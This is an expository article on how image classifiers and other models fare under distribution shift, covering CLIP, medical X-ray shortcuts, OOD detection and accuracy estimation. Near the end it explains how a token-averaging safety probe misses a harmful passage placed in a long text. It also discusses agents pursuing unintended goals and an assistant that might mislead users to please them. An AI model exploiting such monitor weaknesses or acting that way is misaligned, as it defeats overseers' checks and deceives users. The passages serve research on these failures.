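For some shifts, Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. One example was detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The new hospital used different staining and imaging methods, which affected these models very differently.

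Random noise also weakened the pattern when Miller and colleagues added it independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images. The line then explained only 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. Their mathematical model predicts this difference. It gives a straight line if a shift changes the amount of variation equally in all directions, but not if the shift adds variation mainly in directions where the training images hardly varied.

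The line also can't distinguish between models with nearly equal ordinary scores. It would predict almost the same score on a given altered test set for all 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, so it can't explain why their scores on pixelated photographs varied widely.

Networks with better in-distribution accuracy can even have worse accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using a version of Coloured MNIST. They mislabelled some of the training digits and trained each network until it fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The networks that did better in-distribution also did better on these test digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were wrong.

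Sanyal and colleagues repeated this with satellite images of 30 kinds of object, in which the region helped to predict the label during training. They trained more than 400 networks. With 50% label noise, the two accuracies were inversely related among networks that had fitted every label. The relationship was positive for networks trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks trained on noisy labels that had not fitted all of them.

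The proposed cause is memorisation. The features that identify an object can't account for a wrong label, so the network must use irrelevant features to fit it. This does little harm on familiar images, but it makes the network sensitive to changes in those features. In simulations with a linear classifier, more training data with noisy labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. The satellite result used a noise rate of 50%, which is extreme, so it shows that the line can reverse but not that it often does. Milder noise is common in training sets collected automatically from the web.

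### Drawings, toys and overturned chairs

ImageNet-V2 contains the same kind of photograph as the original ImageNet. Three other test sets differ from the original by more, with changes closer in size to the change from handwriting to house numbers.

ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with black-and-white drawings. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) built it from Google image searches for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, with irrelevant results removed by hand. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the 50,000 drawings correctly. It labeled an Afghan hound a mop and a tricycle a safety pin. These mistakes make some sense if it relied on small parts of the picture, such as the strands of the dog's coat.

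ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs from these classes but only 36.1% of the renditions.

ObjectNet varies how people photograph objects rather than the style of the image. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph things in their own homes, with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. A chair might lie on its side. The objects are mostly centred and in full view, which should make them easier to recognise than many in ImageNet, but the leading models of 2012 to 2018 were still 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the set has its own biases, because it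 consists of indoor objects that many people own and can move.

Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-R to challenge Taori and colleagues' finding that artificial alterations don't help with natural shifts. Training a ResNet-50 on heavily distorted photographs raised its accuracy on renditions from 36.1% to 46.8% and left its accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. But when they trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error rate roughly doubled, and none of the distortion methods they tried helped much. As with the digits, an alteration helps with shifts that resemble it, so distorting textures improves accuracy on paintings but does little for French shopfronts.

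### How CLIP left the line

CLIP's lead on ImageNet-V2 was modest compared with its lead on these sets. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, an ordinary network with the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

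(CLIP can score higher on renditions than on ordinary photographs because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from.)

In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI suggests that models trained on ImageNet are like students who study only past exam papers. To test this, OpenAI fit a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost ten points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets didn't improve, so the extra points came from something specific to ImageNet.

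Miller and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale. They applied models trained on ImageNet directly to CIFAR-10, whose classes ImageNet also covers. These models' scores fell from the original CIFAR-10 test set to the rebuilt one, but by less than the scores of models trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual drop comes from training on one particular dataset. This helps explain why ordinary models do better on their own test set than elsewhere, but not how CLIP learned to recognise a sketch.

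### Captions or training images?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, its use in testing, and the training objective that matches images with captions.

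Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, since training on a random subset moves a model along the line, not away from it. To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match these images with their text and another to predict the usual class labels. Both stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so training with the text added no robustness.

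They also tried the reverse, using data like CLIP's but without CLIP's training on captions. They took 15 million captioned web images and trained a network on the images alone. They then assigned class labels by searching the captions for class names, and trained the network further on those labels. Its accuracy was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. They concluded that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied images that nobody has labelled.

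The best caption-trained model in the caption experiment scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a benefit from language might not show at such low accuracies. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reports that ordinary networks trained with labels taken from captions can be even more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same data. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that matching images with text isn't necessary for robustness, but it also suggests that the way labels are taken from captions may matter.

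### Familiar sketches or broader learning?

Varied images might teach a network features that work on styles it has never trained on, or they might simply include the styles in the test. The second explanation is plausible because ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to collect "photos only", with no paintings or drawings, while the web is full of both. Radford and colleagues credited some of CLIP's results to creative content in its training data. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training first on ten times as many labelled ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on renditions by only about one point. They noted that training on Instagram images could help, but that Instagram contains renditions.

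Researchers can separate the two explanations by removing images from the training data and retraining CLIP. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so they have used LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. In *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest match in ImageNet, then removed the LAION images that resembled it more closely than that match did. The retrained CLIP had no closer matches for a test sketch than an ImageNet model has. Its accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near matches can't be the main explanation. When they instead removed images *unlike* the test sets, the remaining images, about 100 million or a quarter of the collection, were enough to match the original robustness.

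Removing the closest matches still leaves many other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, removed whole styles instead. They divided LAION images into natural photographs and renditions, and trained separate CLIP models on each. Much of CLIP's performance depended on training images in the same style as the test images. They concluded that web-scale training only appears to make models generalise to new styles.

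The two results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need training drawings that closely match the ones in the test, but it does much better if it has trained on some drawings. It can apply what it learned from them to other drawings, which is generalisation, though not to an unfamiliar style. "Illusion" seems right for the claim that CLIP had learned to recognise sketches from photographs alone. It fits CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet less well, because those images are ordinary photographs. Web photographs probably include more odd angles and untidy rooms than ImageNet does, but removing a style from the training data doesn't test the effect of that difference.

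### What counts as out-of-distribution now?

A model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen some drawings, blurred photographs and pictures of overturned chairs. A test set of such images still has a different distribution from the training data, because it contains them in different proportions. Almost any test set differs from the training data in this way, so we can infer little from the label "out-of-distribution" about how unfamiliar the images are.

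How severe a shift is also depends on the model. ImageNet-Sketch is a severe shift for a network trained on ImageNet but a much milder one for CLIP. MNIST is in-distribution for even the smallest network trained on digits, but images like it were rare in CLIP's training data. Effective robustness has a related problem. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on ImageNet, which is the training distribution for an ImageNet network but a new dataset for CLIP. CLIP's height above the line therefore measures how it differs from ImageNet models, not how little accuracy it loses outside its own training distribution.

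*LAION-C* (2025) reports that scores on older robustness tests are close to their ceiling, and that web-scale training data already contain common faults such as blur and compression marks. It therefore introduces six distortions designed to be rare even on the web, such as turning a photograph into a mosaic of other images. These were hard for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers. People had been clearly ahead on earlier tests of this kind. Familiarity with the test images is less likely to explain this result than it is to explain CLIP's success on sketches.

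A test set like this can lose its value once its images spread online. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that people could find copies in a training set. The border doesn't help people find other photographs of overturned chairs. Counting those requires access to the training data, which the developers of the largest models rarely publish.

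## Can failure in real use be foreseen?

Several classifiers with excellent test scores have done badly when hospitals or field researchers used them on new data. Researchers can often explain such a failure afterwards, but predicting one from the classifier's outputs or from unlabelled examples of the new data is harder.

### X-rays from another hospital

Medical researchers often evaluate a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

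In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the first two hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

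The training data contained a strong shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the patients' lungs. Networks could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out test set. The Indiana set had only about 40 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the evidence for the shortcut doesn't depend on that size.

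Early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger shortcut, because many datasets took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested a network that had an AUC of about 0.995 on held-out images from its training sources and about 0.70 on images from Spanish hospitals. Its answers depended partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders. The held-out test couldn't expose this because its images came from the same two sources as the training images.

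### A sepsis alarm and wildlife cameras

The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It is a statistical formula, simpler than a neural network, that weights items in the patient's record. Epic, a US medical-records company, fitted it to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. About seven in eight alerts were false. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may account for part of the gap, but a score that was accurate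 only under Epic's definition would not have been useful to the doctors who received the alerts.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network to name the animals in photographs from ten automatic wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of other photographs from those cameras and 41% of photographs from nine cameras elsewhere. Each camera photographs one place from one angle, so a network can easily associate a species with a background.

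Cropping the photographs to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The second rate is still more than twice the first, so the wider background can't fully explain the gap. Lighting, camera angle and the background left inside the crop could all contribute.

### When the ranking survives and when it doesn't

A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't necessarily change which model is best. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) compared 44 chest X-ray models, most of which they had trained on NIH images labelled with 14 findings. They ranked the models by AUC on NIH images and again on images from other sources. They then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

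As with ImageNet-V2, models that did better on familiar images also tended to do better on new ones, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.89 for collections from Vietnam, Stanford and Boston. The correlations don't measure how much accuracy the models lost, because every model can get worse while their ranking stays the same.

On a fourth collection, which tests only for pneumonia, the correlation was just 0.29. Its images are NIH X-rays with new labels added by experts, so a change of hospital can't explain the low correlation. But the task had changed, and average scores over 14 findings are a poor guide to which model is best at one of them, particularly if the new labels also follow a different standard.

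### A classifier that mostly held up

*An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (Padmanaban and Feng, 2026) describes a system whose accuracy fell only slightly at new sites. The system identifies the type of vehicle overtaking a cyclist, which matters because SUVs and pickup trucks tend to cause worse injuries than ordinary cars. One network finds the vehicle in a video frame, and a second assigns it to one of six types. If the second network's confidence is below 60%, the system labels the vehicle "unknown".

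The researchers trained the second network on 16,581 images. Most came from a public collection of car photographs, but 1,918 were frames from a roadside camera in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers tested the network on vehicles passing that camera and on footage from an instrumented bicycle at other sites. The table gives the results for the four most common vehicle types and for all six together, with the Ann Arbor figure first.

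| Vehicle | Number tested | Correct | Unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 1,416 → 126 | 90.7% → 84.9% | 5.5% → 7.1% | 3.8% → 7.9% |
| SUV | 1,984 → 123 | 96.6% → 94.3% | 1.7% → 2.4% | 1.8% → 3.3% |
| Pickup truck | 217 → 27 | 92.2% → 96.3% | 1.4% → 3.7% | 6.5% → 0% |
| Minivan | 126 → 16 | 91.3% → 56.3% | 2.4% → 25.0% | 6.3% → 18.8% |
| All six types | 3,805 → 311 | 93.9% → 88.7% | 3.1% → 5.8% | 3.0% → 5.5% |

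The system held up well on three of these four types but did worse on minivans. The new sites supplied only 16 minivans, and the system abstained on four and mislabelled three. Padmanaban and Feng attribute the drop almost entirely to abstention, and see this as evidence that the confidence threshold worked as intended. Abstention rose more than misclassification, but the rate of wrong answers tripled.

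In total, abstentions and errors both nearly doubled. The error rate among the answers the system gave rose from 3.1% to 5.8%, so the threshold caught only about half of the additional difficult inputs.

The 94% accuracy in Ann Arbor may also be slightly too high. The training frames came from footage at the same site, and the researchers don't report excluding the vehicles in those frames from the test. If some vehicles appeared in both the training and test data, the true drop at new sites is smaller than five points.

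### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A confidence threshold works only if unfamiliar images get low confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that common networks using ReLU, an operation that replaces negative sums with zero, can give unfamiliar inputs high confidence. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

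The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within one region, the same units output zero, so the score of each class k is a linear function, z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.
2. As α grows, the input αx moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one.
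3. In that last region, the gap between the top class k and any other class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). The gap grows with α without limit, and softmax turns a growing gap into confidence approaching 100%.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because it divides the logits by a constant, and a gap between logits that grows without limit will still do so after the division. It also worked poorly on rotated digits.

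The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixels can't exceed full brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise images until an MNIST network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. Half of the images needed a factor of 1.5 or less. After clipping, the network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of all the noise images.

They also tested the network on images nobody had altered to mislead it. In the table, "accepted" means an image passed a confidence threshold that 95% of MNIST's test digits pass. The last two columns show results for a second network, which was trained on digits and noise. For each noise image, the researchers searched similar images for the one that made this network most confident, then trained the network to divide its confidence in that image equally among the ten digits.

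| Test images | Mean confidence | Accepted | Mean confidence, noise training | Accepted, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 95% | 98.6% | 95% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% | 75.2% | 31.3% |
| Clothing | 65.4% | 12.1% | 23.9% | 0.3% |
| Grey photographs | 49.2% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% | 16.2% | 4.2% |

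The ordinary network was less confident about images that looked less like digits, so a confidence threshold would have rejected nearly all the photographs, but it would still have accepted more than a third of the letters. Some of those acceptances are unavoidable, because a handwritten O can be identical to a zero. Training on noise worked very well for noise and clothing but hardly helped with letters, which are probably the more realistic problem for a digit reader.

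Confidence was much less reliable for colour photographs. In the same experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 78% of SVHN's house numbers and 82% of noise images at the equivalent threshold. We therefore can't assume that networks in general will reject noise as easily as the MNIST network did.

### Accurate, but poor at knowing when to reject

A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at recognising its own mistakes. In the 1992 census trial, the system from OCR Systems misread 1.56% of the students' digits, about the same share as the person who labelled them. Wilkinson and colleagues also measured how quickly each system's error rate fell as it rejected its least confident answers.

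Let e be the error rate without any rejection, and q the share of the first rejected digits that the system had misread. As the system begins to reject digits, the error rate on the remaining digits changes with slope e − q relative to the share rejected. If the system rejects digits at random, q equals e and the error rate doesn't change. If it rejects only misread digits, q is 1 and the slope is e − 1, the steepest possible decline.

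The slope for OCR Systems was only 4% of this ideal, which means that only about 5% of the digits it rejected first were errors. For the 25 other entries with confidence values, the slope ranged from 24% to 72% of the ideal. For one of AT&T's entries, nearly 70% of the digits rejected first were errors.

Wilkinson and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's results. According to these curves, rejecting 10% of the digits lowers the error rate of OCR Systems only from 1.56% to about 1.5%, but lowers that of AT&T's best entry from 3.2% to about 0.7%. A buyer who could pass a tenth of the digits to a clerk would therefore have done better with AT&T's entry, even though it made twice as many errors on the full test.

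OCR Systems' poor rejection slopes on digits and capital letters probably came from how the system calculated its confidence values. On capitals, its slope was under 1% of the ideal, even though it misread 5.7% of them, about as many as several rivals. That error rate counts against the explanation that it had already solved the easy cases and had only errors left that no confidence score could identify. On small letters, its slope was 50% of the ideal, which was ordinary for this trial.

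### Detecting an unfamiliar class

Researchers have developed many other scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. A detector computes a familiarity score S(x) from the network's outputs or internal responses and accepts the input if S(x) reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. Others measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, or compare statistics of the responses in several layers.

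*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether training a more accurate classifier also improves detection. The study used 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. It combined each version with 21 detectors and measured how well the detectors distinguished ImageNet's classes from new ones.

Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. The correlation above that level was only −0.08, so it seems safer to conclude that further accuracy stopped helping than that it harmed detection. Most of the models below 76% were adversarially trained, so the improvement in that range may reflect the training method rather than accuracy.

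The best detector depended on how the classifier was trained. The combination of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in the results, more than either did alone. Several detectors did best, or nearly best, on the standard ResNet-50, the model researchers usually develop them on. Krumpl and colleagues found that some modern training methods squeeze a network's features closer together and narrow the range of its highest scores. This leaves less information for detectors that look for unusually large responses. A detector's published result may therefore not apply to a classifier that was trained differently.

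Recognising new classes is also a different task from recognising mistakes on familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues report separate AUCs for three pairs of groups, in per cent:

| Detector | New classes or correctly classified images | New classes or misclassified images | Correctly classified or misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
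| Statistics from several layers (GRAM) | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The last detector recognised new classes most consistently, but it was no better than chance at finding errors on familiar classes. Softmax confidence was quite good at finding such errors, which is also why it often mistook them for new classes. So anyone who wants a warning before *any* wrong answer needs more than a single novelty detector.

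Even the best detectors often fail when a new class looks much like a known one. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues collected 655 ImageNet test images that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a tropical fish, but is labeled "electric ray". With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of classifier and detector they tested accepted at least 51% of these images as familiar. ResNet-50 with its best detector accepted 80%.

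These mislabeled ImageNet images are harder to detect than a typical new object, because the people who built ImageNet had accepted their wrong labels. On an earlier test with new classes, the best rate was almost four times lower. However, many earlier tests took new classes from other image collections, so a detector could benefit from differences in style between the collections. Using images from ImageNet itself largely removes that advantage.

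### A new class or a new style?

A digit classifier should reject a letter, because none of its ten answers would be right. A digit in an unusual font is also unfamiliar, but the classifier should answer if it can recognise the digit. A detector that measures only distance from the training data may reject both.

Rejecting every input that differs from the training data can discard many correct answers. The best network trained only on MNIST was 96% accurate on the USPS digits. A detector that correctly flagged all 2,007 of these digits as different from MNIST and rejected them would avoid about 80 errors but lose more than 1,900 correct answers.

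Spratling argues that whether a classifier should answer depends on whether its answer would be right, not on how far the image is from the training data. His test therefore counts it as a success when the classifier accepts an image it labels correctly or rejects one it would label wrongly. Rejecting a digit it would label correctly counts as a failure, even if the digit's style is new.

This also fills a gap in the usual scores for novelty detection. They measure only which images a system accepts, so a system that detects every new class but labels all accepted images at random can still score highly. Spratling also uses one threshold for all types of test image, because a user can't choose a separate one for each kind of unexpected image. The threshold is set to accept 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right. The networks he tested almost always did worst on adversarial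 images or meaningless ones such as noise.

Under this definition, though, a rejection method has to predict whether the classifier is right. That is close to the original problem, and it is harder than detecting that an image looks different from the training data.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital or a cycling researcher may need to know only how many of a classifier's answers are wrong, not which ones. Unlabelled images from the new site are often easy to get, and several methods use them to estimate accuracy.

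Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced one of the simplest, average thresholded confidence:

1. Run the classifier on labelled held-out images from the source and record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence below it equals the error rate.
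3. Run the classifier on unlabelled images from the target.
4. Use the share of target images below the threshold as the estimated error rate.

If a digit reader misreads 30 of 1,000 source digits, the threshold goes just above the 30 lowest confidences. If the reader's confidence then falls below that threshold on 260 of 2,000 target digits, the estimated error rate is 13%. The estimate is correct if the reader misreads 260 target digits, even if they aren't the same 260, because confident errors can offset correct answers with low confidence.

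An older approach averages the classifier's confidences and uses the average as the estimated accuracy. This requires the classifier to be calibrated on the target data, and after a shift it rarely is. Garg and colleagues' method allows confidences to be too high or too low overall, as long as the share of inputs above the same threshold still roughly matches the accuracy. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests that included digits, damaged photographs, new versions of ImageNet and data from real applications.

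The method can fail completely when a classifier relies on a shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, a network that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time when the link between colour and label is reversed. Red and green remain about equally common, so the network is equally confident in both cases and the estimated accuracy would stay near 85%.

### Why no method works for every shift

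Garg and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data unless the available information also determines the correct labelling rule for that data. In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target data.

Suppose the source data contains equal numbers of handwritten fours and nines, and 90% of the fours and 40% of the nines have an open top. A classifier that labels open shapes "4" and closed shapes "9" is 75% accurate on this data. In the target data, half the shapes are open, compared with 65% in the source data.

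There are at least two possible reasons:

- *Label shift.* People write each digit as before, but nines have become more common. For half the shapes to be open, 80% of the digits must be nines. The classifier's accuracy is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
- *Covariate shift.* An open shape is as likely to be a four as before, and only the frequency of open shapes has changed. An open shape is a four 69% of the time, and a closed one is a nine 86% of the time, so accuracy is about 77%.

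The unlabelled images and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases. Any method using only these gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be wrong for at least one of them, however much unlabelled data there is.

Such estimates can still be useful, because real shifts aren't arbitrary, but the proof means that each one relies on an assumption about what has changed, even if nobody states it. Labelling examples from the target avoids that assumption. With 200 correctly labelled examples chosen at random, and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a drop in accuracy like the one with the wildlife cameras, but not a small one.

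### When models agree

A second method compares the answers of several networks without knowing which are right. In the earlier pattern called accuracy on the line, a model's accuracy on shifted data follows a line when plotted against its accuracy on familiar data. Finding this line normally requires labels for both sets of data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, where this pattern holds, the rate at which two neural networks agree usually follows almost the same line.

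One can measure how often pairs of networks agree on source images and on unlabelled target images, fit a line to those rates, and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. If the agreement rates don't fall near a line, the estimate isn't trustworthy.

The paper found the pattern across many networks and datasets but expressly doesn't claim that it is universal. Agreement is informative only if networks that make more mistakes also disagree more. Networks that all learned the same shortcut could make the same mistakes and still agree. With underspecification, by contrast, copies of a network may differ on shifted data, and their disagreement can warn of errors.

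### Ranking models before there is any target data

Mahbub and Biswas's method, STAMP, needs no images from the target. It assumes that a good model's output should change little between images that mean the same thing and much more between images that don't.

For chest X-rays, they took 2,000 pairs of images from the same patient at nearby visits and 2,000 pairs from different patients. Each model outputs 14 probabilities for an image. With D_same as the average squared distance between the outputs within same-patient pairs, and D_random as the average for the other pairs,

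STAMP = 1 − D_same / D_random

If the averages are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. If a model responds to the scanner settings or the patient's position, its output will tend to vary between visits, which lowers its score. But two X-rays of one patient also share the patient's build and perhaps a pacemaker, so a model that responds to those could score well too.

Across the 44 X-ray models, STAMP's rank correlation with AUC was 0.84 to 0.86 on the collections from Vietnam, Stanford and Boston. It was 0.31 on the pneumonia test. The averages over all four collections allow a comparison with other methods:

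| Information used to rank the models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AUC on labelled NIH images | 0.727 |
| STAMP, on NIH images | 0.715 |
| Thresholded confidence, on target images | 0.380 |
| Agreement between models, on target images | 0.320 |

STAMP ranked the models much better than the two methods that use target images, but no better than the models' ordinary test scores did. The comparison also puts those two methods at a disadvantage, because they are meant to estimate the accuracy of classifiers that choose one class. These models give separate probabilities for 14 findings, and the target score is an AUC.

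The results for ordinary photographs are more encouraging. Among 27 ImageNet models, the correlation between STAMP and accuracy was 0.98 on ObjectNet and at least 0.90 on four other shifted test sets. These correlations are high partly because models with better ImageNet accuracy also do better on the other test sets. After the researchers corrected for this, correlations of 0.66 to 0.95 remained, so STAMP helped predict performance beyond what ImageNet accuracy already showed.

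STAMP can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't estimate how accurate the chosen model will be. It also gives each model a single score regardless of where the model will be used, so it can't show that a model will work in one hospital and fail in another. Mahbub and Biswas improved the pneumonia result from 0.31 to 0.66 by calculating the score from the models' pneumonia outputs alone, but this required knowing what the new test would measure.

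### From short texts to long ones

Some changes in input are predictable because they are part of how people will use the system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one such case. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing types of probe had difficulty classifying long texts after being trained on short ones.

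The way a probe combines its evidence can make it fail on long texts. A simple probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of about −0.98, so the probe misses it.

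Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 4 for both texts. The researchers found that a probe built on this idea handled length much better. But taking the maximum also gives a long harmless text more chances for one token to score high by accident. A developer can check for both problems before release by testing the probe on long harmless documents, both with the same short passages inserted and without them.

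## What does this suggest about how general AI systems will behave in new situations?

People also use the classifier results in arguments about AI assistants, such as Claude and ChatGPT, and about agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Because some networks can read digits in styles they never trained on, an optimist might expect an assistant trained to be honest in ordinary conversations to be honest in unusual ones too. A pessimist might expect the assistant's good behaviour to depend on accidental cues, since other networks relied on colour or background instead of shape.

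Both arguments rely on the assumption that trained tendencies to act carry over to new conditions the way recognition does. But an assistant might correctly identify a statement as misleading and still make it, because its training rewarded pleasing the user. A digit classifier's only action is to name a digit, so the digit experiments provide little evidence about whether a system will act on what it recognizes.

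### New situations without an agreed answer

Researchers can score a network on a digit in a new font because nearly everyone agrees on the label, but people may not agree on what an assistant should do in a new situation. Suppose an assistant that handles a company's email finds signs that a manager has falsified safety records. Some people would want it to alert the authorities, others would want it to ask the user first, and its developers may never have considered the case. Observers can record what the assistant does, but they can't score it until someone decides what it should have done.

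Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created a small example of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line lay on the way. This is a mistake only if the designers meant "the line" rather than "the yellow thing", and the training reward never distinguished the two.

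Agents also differ from classifiers in that their actions affect what they encounter next. Misreading a digit on one envelope doesn't change which envelope a classifier sees next, but an agent that takes one unusual step may reach a situation less like its training data, and its next step may take it even further from that data.

### A skilled agent that runs past the coin

In the best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin. The obstacles varied between levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

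The agent had learned a general skill from the varied training levels, but it could not learn from them to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every one.

This is hard to see from the agent's raw score. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

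Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent still acts capably in the new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the intended reward. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour. To detect it, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a rule with no goal. For an agent in a small grid world that kept going to where its target used to be, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without, so the path was about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable if the agent had a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the figures were 72 with a goal and 69 without, which slightly favours the explanation without a goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in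 larger environments.

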